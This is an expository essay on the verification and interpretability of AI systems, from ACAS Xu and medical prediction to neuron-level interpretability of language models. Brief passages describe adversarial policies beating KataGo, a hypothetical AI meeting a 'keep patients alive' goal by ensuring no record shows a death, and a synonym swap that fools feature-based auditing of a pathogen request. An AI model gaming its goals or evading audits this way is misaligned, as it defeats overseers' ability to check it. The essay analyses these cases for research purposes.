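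ACAS Xu looks up the current situation in a table that scores each advisory, and picks the one with the best score. To make the table, engineers wrote a mathematical model of how two aircraft move, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and an optimisation program calculated a score for every advisory in a huge number of situations. The table is not quite hand-written, because people chose the model and the penalties but not the individual scores, just as nobody chooses a network's weights.

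The table takes up more than 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls too large for older aircraft computers. If each score takes four bytes, the table holds about 500 million scores, and checking one per second without a break would take about 16 years.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes shrinking the table by training neural networks to reproduce its scores. The best-known version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each has 300 units across its middle layers and about 13,000 learned numbers, so the full set has about 600,000 and takes up roughly 3 MB. In simulated encounters, the networks performed as well as the table.

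Anyone could look up any score in the ACAS X tables, but the tables still gave bad advice in places. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) checked the airliner version while the FAA was developing it, starting from geometry instead of the scores. They surrounded each aircraft with a puck-shaped zone that the other must not enter. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, the other will arrive in 20 seconds, and the zone extends 100 feet above and below. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then climbs at 25 feet a second, the aircraft will be 375 feet higher when the other arrives. With only 8 seconds left, it would gain 75 feet, so advice to climb would come too late.

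Jeannin and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a formula for when an advisory is safe. They then proved that if the aircraft start out safe, and the system changes its advisory only to one that satisfies the formula, the aircraft never collide, however many times the advisory changes. The proof depends on assumptions, such as how fast the pilot reacts (*Refactoring-as-Propositions*, 2026). Software checked the proof, but it still took people hundreds of hours of work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

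The team compared the formula with the tables' advice. In some situations the two conflicted, and a pilot who followed the advice exactly could still collide. Not every conflict was a fault, because the system can sometimes prevent the collision by issuing a stronger advisory later, so the team also worked out when this was possible. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to an intruder that chooses its own manoeuvres.

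The team found the faults without anyone reading the tables from end to end. They needed a short specification, a proof about it, and a computer to compare it with the entries. That comparison is easy with a lookup table because each entry is a separate case, but the table is too large for a person to inspect the way a doctor could inspect rule 037.

Katz and colleagues also used their solver, Reluplex, to check ten properties that the networks should have. It proved, for example, that 42 of the 45 networks never rate "clear of conflict" best when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. A drone that is well separated in height from the intruder, and has just received the advisory "weak left", should either keep that advisory or be told that it is clear of conflict, but Reluplex found a situation where one network did neither.

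Each of these properties concerns a single answer, whereas a collision results from a series of answers and the movements that follow them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and worked backwards from the cells in which the aircraft collide to find where such flights could have begun. If a dangerous path might have appeared only because the cells were too coarse, they made the cells smaller. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found flights that ended in a collision, a weakness the simulations had not revealed. The result applies to the early networks, so it does not show whether the original table would have prevented those collisions.

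A newer design, the Safety Net, combines the two. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a verifier divides the possible situations into boxes along the lines of the table and checks whether the network can give any advice in a box that the table would not. If it can, the system keeps the part of the table for that box and uses it instead of the network. In an earlier study of the turning advisories, the network agreed with the table 95.4% of the time in one configuration and 95.8% in another. The extracts from the table took up only 162 kB and 39 kB, but the networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, at least forty times as much as the 45 early networks.

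Most networks lack an exact specification, but here the old system's table provides one. A verifier can check whether the network agrees with the table, but a proof of agreement shows only that the network is as safe as the table, since it would repeat any bad advice the table contains.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes saving space without a neural network by storing the logic as a binary decision diagram. This is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits that merges branches leading to the same answers. These diagrams come from the symbolic tradition, and engineers have long used them to verify computer chips. But nobody could judge a large diagram by reading it, just as nobody could judge the table that way.

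### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, a group of American institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who trained the project's neural networks, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The neural networks were the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network ranked the patient who died as higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

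Another program in the comparison learned if-then rules from the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this rule would be dangerous as a guide to treatment, since asthma makes pneumonia worse. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because the hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

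Testing could not have caught the mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of ordinary patients die, that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, and that 25% of them would die at home. A program that learns from the records will predict 5% for asthmatic patients, and this will be correct when the team tests it on other records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital sends those patients home because of the prediction, 25% of them will die. The program predicts who dies under the usual care, while the hospital needs to know who would die without it. In the terms used earlier, the program passes verification but fails validation.

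People could catch the error by reading the rule because it was short, used words doctors use, and contradicted something every doctor knew. Luck also played some part, since the rule appeared in a different program from the one the team wanted to use. Nobody saw the rule in the network, which had probably picked up the same pattern because it learned from the same records. The team could have corrected for asthma, but it worried about similar patterns the rule learner might have missed, so it chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

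Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a method that adds up one curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts. A doctor can view each curve on a graph. On records of about 14,000 patients, this model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8% of the time, slightly better than random forests at 84.6% and logistic regression at 84.3%. The test did not include the 1990s networks. The graphs showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Because the model adds its curves together, a doctor can flatten the asthma curve without changing the others.

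In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the formula corrected its worst mistake less often, which seems to suggest the opposite. But those participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, whereas the doctors were looking for medically unsound rules before anyone used the program. Nobody measured how many other bad rules the doctors missed.

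The network was also easier to inspect than it seems from the story. A tester could have entered the same patient with and without asthma and seen that the network predicted a lower risk with asthma. This test works because asthma is a named input. A tester can check a few dozen inputs one at a time, but there are soon too many combinations to check.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument that hospitals, courts and banks should not use opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She finds that the difference in accuracy between complicated and simple methods is often insignificant on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful variables, such as age, blood pressure or number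 of previous arrests.

Her main example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product used by American courts, whose formula is a trade secret.

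Rudin also objects to the usual remedy of keeping the opaque model and adding a simpler one to explain it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

More generally, she expects readable models to exist because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. If that group is large, it probably contains at least one that people can read. She and her colleagues argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that this is especially likely when the outcome is hard to predict. For example, every method of predicting rearrest gets about a third of the cases wrong, so a complicated model has little extra to learn.

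Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), who had no stake in the argument, found something similar in medicine. They reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, there was no difference in performance on average. Machine learning looked better in the other comparisons, which had weaker designs.

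The rule has exceptions, and the newer methods keep improving. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the best earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Those earlier methods were mostly large collections of decision trees, which nobody can read either. Rudin also concedes that a good readable model takes more work, because somebody who knows the subject has to find it. Even so, for predictions from a modest table of named facts, the loss of readability seems to have been largely a choice. A hospital that adopts an opaque model for such a task usually gives up the ability to inspect it and gains little or nothing in return.

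### Chess and the end of a formula

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain, is a case where the network is clearly better. Until 2020 it scored positions with a hand-written formula that added up points for the pieces, the squares they could reach, king safety, pawns with a clear path to promotion and many other things, with separate values for the middle and end of the game. A user who typed "eval" got a table showing how much each element had contributed, similar to MYCIN's answer to HOW.

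In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a kind that Yu Nasu had designed for the Japanese game shogi. It had about 10 million weights, and its inputs recorded where each piece stood in relation to the king. In tens of thousands of test games, the new version gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. A player with a 90-point advantage scores about 63% against the weaker one, a very large gain between programs that already played far better than any human. Stockfish kept its hand-written formula alongside the network until 2024, when version 16.1 removed it.

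The first networks learned from positions that the old version had scored by searching several moves ahead, so they indirectly learned some of the chess knowledge that people had developed over decades and written into it. That knowledge was no longer explicit, so developers could no longer see that a position scored badly because of the king, or change the value of one feature without affecting the rest.

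The formula had been less transparent than it looked. Developers kept a change only if it won enough test games, and an automatic procedure set many of the values. A reader could see that a well-placed knight earned a bonus but not why the bonus had that size, and the same was true of the .8 in MYCIN. By 2020 the project already relied on testing, which works unusually well in chess because the results are indisputable, games take few resources to play, and a bad move hurts nobody. The rules of chess and the search procedure also remain ordinary code.

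Even in board games, a strong program can have strange faults. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. It led KataGo to misjudge stones arranged in a ring. The amateur player Kellin Pelrine then learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games against a top program. The millions of games KataGo had played against itself had not exposed the weakness.

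### Tasks with no rules to lose

Many of the tasks that made neural networks famous have no hand-written system to compare with the learned one. Nobody had written a working set of rules for recognising a dog, for example. When the deep network of Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up described patches of each picture with formulas that people had designed, then used a statistical classifier on the results. The network therefore replaced a method that already had learned parameters with one that had more.

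Rudin's argument is hard to apply to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. She and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify an answer by showing similar parts of training images, but a network still determines what counts as similar.

Open-ended conversation is much the same. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English and explain why it had moved one of them. It was limited to the blocks, and no one managed to extend the approach to general conversation, so there is no readable equivalent to compare with today's chatbots.

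Translation is the exception among language tasks, because a working hand-written system existed. SYSTRAN translated with hand-written dictionaries and grammatical rules, and Google used it for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical method. In 2016 it moved to neural networks, which by its own measurements made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical system. Leaving SYSTRAN meant giving up rules that people could read and correct word by word, but few users seem to have missed them, because a poor translation in a web browser is rarely dangerous.

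### From requirement to code

Makers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard, which links each system requirement to more detailed requirements, then to lines of code, and then to tests. An inspector can follow these links in either direction. If a requirement leads to no code, something is missing, and if a piece of code leads back to no requirement, someone has to explain why it is there. The standard assigns software a level from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure would not affect safety, and requires more evidence at the higher levels.

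The chain exists because testing alone cannot provide enough confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A catastrophic failure should happen at most about once in a billion flying hours. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. The test would therefore have to last about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running at once would need more than a century.

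Careful design can make up for limited testing. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, a failure-free test justifies expecting about ten times as many further hours without failure. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough for that year, and each year of safe flying then justifies confidence in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet understand learned systems well enough to have that confidence in them. They would rather surround those systems with simpler guards that conventional methods can check.

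Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's behaviour comes from its data, and that its weights have no meaning a person could link to a requirement. For example, none of the 600,000 numbers in the ACAS Xu networks is there because of the rule about an intruder straight ahead. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, and they want regulators to approve machine learning on aircraft, so they have no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

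Test coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, also stops being useful for neural networks. If an ordinary program sounds an alarm below 500 feet and every test takes place at 10,000 feet, coverage will show that the alarm code never ran. In a network, every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test gives 100% coverage and the figure doesn't show what remains untested.

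Expert systems would have struggled to meet the same standard, because half of those in the NASA survey had no written requirements to trace. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when symbolic AI uses logical deduction, software can guarantee that each step follows from the premises, but somebody still has to show that the premises are true.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also does not treat rules as safe by default. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers symbolic AI for the first time, together with reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's summary of the draft, explains that symbolic AI is included because people write every step of an ordinary program, while a reasoning engine derives its own conclusions from its knowledge base. For certification, then, the important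 distinction is whether engineers can trace a program's behaviour to a requirement, which they cannot do for a neural network or an expert system like MYCIN.

### The rules in 2026

Both regulators accept that the old method is not enough. The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. The two regulators have responded differently.

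EASA is writing general rules first. In its guidance, it asks developers to show that the training data are complete and representative, that the network works on cases it has not seen, and that it still works when the input changes slightly. According to the blog's summary, a precise description of the system's permitted operating conditions takes the place of the missing links to requirements. An inspector can check whether an output occurred within those conditions, but can no longer trace it to a rule. EASA has said that at first it will accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in software at levels A or B.

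These rules are not yet law. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still preparing its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and write general rules later. Its main example so far is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends an economical cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the software is at level D, the lowest level that still requires evidence. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA made no allowance for the network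 being only a small part of a larger program. This agreement shows that a regulator can approve a network for a task where a mistake only wastes some fuel. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June by the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems for jobs like flight control and collision avoidance.

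The two regulators may eventually rely on a common standard, as they do for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards, have been working on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. It adds a chain of steps for the learned part, from requirements through data and training to tests of the trained network, before the usual chain for the software that runs it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

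Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's more basic worry about the standard is that it focuses on how developers build a network instead of on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. Even with these measurements, an inspector would be judging the network by its outward behaviour, because nothing inside it corresponds to a line of code.

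The first edition of the new standard will apply only to levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on how to handle A and B. Today's airliner collision-avoidance system is level B software, so the standard would not cover a neural network that replaced it. Yet researchers have proved more about networks for collision avoidance than for almost any other task.

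## Whether the opacity comes from the method or the subject matter

Stockfish's developers replaced a formula that people could read with a neural network that nobody could, so in chess the opacity clearly came from the change of method. Image recognition and open conversation are harder to judge, because no readable program ever did those jobs well. Perhaps any program that could hold a conversation would be unreadable, however people built it. If so, switching to neural networks did not make conversational programs less readable than they had to be, and their history is much weaker evidence that a change of method can make AI harder to check.

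### The word "sprinkler"

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the older methods were never as clear as people believe. His essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts with a diagram like those of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies cause and effect. In it, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. A program can use the diagram to work out, for example, the probability that it rained if the pavement is wet.

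Wentworth objects that the words help the reader but do nothing in the program. The same arithmetic could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced the words with random strings, the program would give the same answers, but nobody could tell what it was about. MYCIN's rule 037 would become something like "if A is 2, B is 1, C is 3 and D is false, there is evidence of .8 for E". The program would still compute .64, but the physician who thought .8 was too high would no longer have any basis for objecting to it.

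Wentworth argues that interpreting a program means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and that naming a part does not make that connection. Someone still has to test whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees, just as they would test a neuron. He adds that people may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their opacity is obvious, whereas a familiar word can make people think they understand a part when they don't. The apartment-price experiments give this some support, since people who could see the formula were no better at noticing its worst mistake than those who could not.

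The argument applies less well to MYCIN than to a diagram that a program learns from data. MYCIN got its facts by asking a doctor questions in English. When the doctor answered the question about where the patient caught the infection, their reading of it settled what that input meant. The asthma entry in the pneumonia records got its meaning in the same way, from the hospital staff who filled it in. A program that learns from camera images has no such source of meaning, because nobody gives it a fact labeled "tree".

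A reviewer of the essay agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far, because interpretability also depends on size. Suppose one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers and a neural network needs 5,000. The network is clearly harder to interpret, since a person could work out what five numbers mean by changing them one at a time. But if one method needs a trillion numbers and the network needs a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. The reviewer suggested the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant, inscrutable messes.

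Another reply is that a model's structure can be meaningful even without labels. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues published a program that learns handwritten characters by building them from pen strokes, and the strokes from smaller movements. If someone deleted all the names in the program, they could still run one piece, see that it draws a curve, and restore its name. This works because the designers allowed the program to learn only combinations of parts that people recognise. Some much larger programs also have this kind of structure. No single person understands an entire video-game engine, but a programmer can find and fix the part that handles collisions.

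Game engines and epidemic simulators cover subjects that people already had theories about, such as mechanics and the spread of disease, and the programs' parts come from those theories. There is no comparable theory of office manners or of what makes an explanation convincing. A program that also learned those subjects might need billions of parts, and nobody knows whether a person could still recognise them.

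### Linear models that nobody can follow

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He distinguished three properties that people confuse:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and step makes sense on its own.
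- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single best answer.

Linear models clearly do better than neural networks on algorithmic transparency. Simulatability depends mostly on size, so a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton agrees here with the reviewer who compared 5 numbers with 5,000.

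Decomposability is less secure than it looks, because the meaning of a weight depends on which other variables are in the model. Lipton's example is the link between flu and vaccination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study includes 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people. Of the old people, 800 are vaccinated and 10% of those catch flu, against 20% of the other 200. Of the young people, 200 are vaccinated and 1% of those catch flu, against 2% of the other 800. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but overall 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu and only 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people do. A model that leaves out age will therefore give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, while a model that includes age will give it a weight that lowers the predicted risk, even though the weight has the same clear label in both models.

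Lipton also points out that to match a deep network, linear models often need inputs that specialists have heavily processed, while the network may work from raw data that people understand better. Choosing the linear model then means giving up inputs that people understand to get a learning procedure that they understand.

Wentworth and his reviewer can both be right because Wentworth's point is about decomposability and his reviewer's is about simulatability. Neither discusses whether anyone can prove that a system meets a specification.

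### Tyres are usually black

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a writer who goes by the name 1a3orn attributes the opacity to the subject matter. 1a3orn argues that any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent nearly everything people write about, and so would be hard to understand whatever its form. This is a reply to the common complaint that language models consist of enormous tables of numbers, called matrices, that nobody can read, and that the field should therefore use something else. Legg's theorem, that a general predictor must be about as complex as what it can predict, also suggests that the opacity comes from the subject matter.

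1a3orn also argues that matrices are the most readable of the systems known to produce general intelligence. The other example is the brain, whose cells fire at different times and whose connections are hard to measure. The units of an artificial network work in step, and researchers can read, copy or change any number in it. Researchers had already used this access to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and to redirect a maze-solving program with a single change to its internal activity.

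This shows only that matrices are easier to study than brains. Two kinds of system are a small sample, and what people have built so far is weak evidence of what they could build. The prediction that any equally good text model would be just as hard to interpret is plausible but untested, because nobody has built a second kind of text model that good.

A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. A generally capable AI must contain the fact that tyres are usually black. Either people write that fact into the program or the program learns it. If people write it, they must also write that muddy tyres look brown, that some bicycle tyres are white, and so on for every other subject, until the program is too long for anyone to read. (Cyc, the longest-running attempt to write down common sense by hand, has been going since 1984.) If the program learns it, people can read the learning procedure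 but not necessarily what it learned. GPT-3's learning procedure, for example, is short, but what it learned is stored in 175 billion weights. Storing the same knowledge as a diagram like Pearl's would not make it much easier to read if the diagram had 175 billion unlabelled arrows.

A much smaller model would not avoid the problem. An adult knows perhaps 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word, even if it used none for grammar or facts.

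The argument shows that a capable system's knowledge would be hard to read, but the rest of the system might still be readable. Before language models, some researchers, including people at MIRI, hoped to build a system with separate parts. One part would hold beliefs about the world in a known format and revise them by a known rule. Another would state the system's goals, and a short procedure would choose actions by comparing their expected results with those goals. People might never read all the beliefs, but they could read the goals and prove properties of the procedure. Older programs had a modest version of this separation. MYCIN kept its inference engine apart from its rules, and Stockfish still searches for moves with ordinary code, although a neural network now scores the positions.

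In a language model, the same weights that store facts about tyres also determine how the model weighs evidence and what it tries to do. Training the model to be helpful adjusts those weights instead of filling in a separate list of goals. If symbolic AI could realistically have provided a readable statement of a system's goals, the field lost that by choosing neural networks.

It's doubtful that a readable statement of an AI system's goals would have helped much. A goal such as "keep the patients alive" refers to patients, and the system's concept of a patient would be among its unreadable beliefs. If it had learned to treat patients' electronic records as the patients themselves, it could pursue this clearly stated goal by making sure that no record ever showed a death. Stockfish avoids this difficulty because the rules of chess define checkmate exactly. Nobody has built a general system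 with readable goals separate from its beliefs, so whether they would help remains untested.

### What neurons respond to

These essays were mostly written without much evidence about how readable large networks are. Several groups published some in late 2026. Until then, most researchers had thought that individual neurons were the wrong units to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. To read the network, people would first have to separate those concepts, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

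Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), disagrees. He helped find the original evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he misread, and works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction separately, as a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

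Cammarata thinks many neurons looked muddled because they grow during training the way a branch grows twigs. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one function or three is a matter of judgement, and he warns that the 90% figure depends on where people draw the line. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

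His result for an older image network, InceptionV1, bears most directly on whether the method or the subject matter causes the opacity. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the design without changing the network's size or training images. Both versions were neural networks trained on the same images, so neither the subject matter nor neural networks in general can have made the first version hard to interpret. The cause was apparently in details of the design, which engineers had later improved for other reasons.

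Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata tested the idea on a different model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs for each piece of text, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was probably an easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and put back the outputs that its description predicted, which repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly repair. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

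In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related ideas.

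The "John" neuron illustrates Wentworth's point that a label needs testing, because its automatic description missed its most consistent effect. But the neuron is also evidence against his claim that labels on hand-written models are no better than labels on neurons. Researchers had to run experiments to label it, whereas a programmer who writes a rule about John already knows what the rule is for.

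The results also make it harder to say that networks are unreadable simply because they represent so much. Qwen3-32B learned from an enormous range of human writing, yet people can apparently identify the main function of most of its neurons. 1a3orn had predicted "great initial interpretive difficulty", which roughly matches the years it took researchers to get this far. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but still attributed the difficulty to the data, and cautioned that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on models whose design is secret.

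### A labelled part and a checked system

Being able to label a system's parts is different from being able to verify the system. The three rules about p, q, r and s are each readable, but together they imply both s and not s. A system can also be verified without labels. In the 2026 competition, a tool proved every local robustness property set for VGGNet-16, although nobody had explained what the network's weights do. The findings of Cammarata, of Tigges and colleagues, and of Shone and Dunlap are about labels, and none shows that a model meets a specification.

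The number of parts is one obstacle to understanding a neural network, as Wentworth's reviewer said it would be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models and counted the neurons each needed to keep its error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word piece. At one neuron a second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the neurons the largest model needs for a single word piece, and the labels would not explain how those neurons work together.

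The small share of neurons that nobody understands is another obstacle. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and about 3.3 million poles (two per neuron), so 2–4% comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. That matters little to someone who wants to know roughly how the model works, but a great deal to someone who has to rule out a hidden behaviour.

Labels can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to social emotions because they had not corrected their statistics for the many comparisons they made. Méloux and colleagues list several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned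 nothing to explain. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

A correct label may also stop applying when the wording changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a request about cultivating a pathogen. The strongest features in a sparse autoencoder described that kind of culture until someone replaced a word with a synonym, after which they described workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have refused the first request and allowed the second. In GPT-2, the most fragile model tested, one well-chosen synonym left only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, averaged over the layers. Part of this change reflected a real change in the model's behavior, because GPT-2's prediction of the next word also changed in 21% of such cases.

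Ladner and Althoff, who did this work, also adapted the tools from the verification competition to prove limits on how far a sparse autoencoder can differ from the layer it imitates. When they retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders with such a proof in mind, the proved limit fell by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a change of wording. Their proofs treat each layer separately. They provide a check on the labels, and people need that check before they can rely on the labels to check the model.

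Labels are enough to disprove some claims about a whole system. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. One surviving trace refutes the claim that a model has forgotten something, but proving the claim would require ruling out traces anywhere in the model, which takes more than a list of labels.

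The neurons did less well on tasks that require catching every case. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. But they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, so they may improve on the mixed results of earlier interpretability tools in AuditBench.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Some researchers have turned an explanation of a network into a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention step, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of possible inputs.

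The researchers first worked out that each network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31, about 23% to 30 and almost none to the others, so the network outputs 31. The network has less margin for error when the two largest numbers are close together.

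The team then wrote 102 procedures for proving that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. The simplest runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. Its result is exact, but each extra number in the input multiplies the computation by 64.

A shorter proof uses the network's structure. The researchers proved that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For the input 10, 20, 31, 5, the simple inputs keep 31 as the largest number and 5 as the last, and fill the other places with at most one further number, such as 10 twice or 20 twice. If the network gets all of these right in every order, it also gets the original right. The proof has to check only the simple inputs, and can assume the worst-case order for each.

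Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The network pays little attention to numbers far below the largest, so a proof can treat them all alike and assume the worst of them is present.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | About 2 million | 70.2% |

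Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the numbers it had to take unchanged from the network. The count fell from about a billion for the first proof to about 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. Better understanding made the proofs shorter but the guarantees weaker, because the explanations were not exactly right and the proofs had to assume the worst about whatever the explanations left out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading any explanation of a network, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a strong guarantee.

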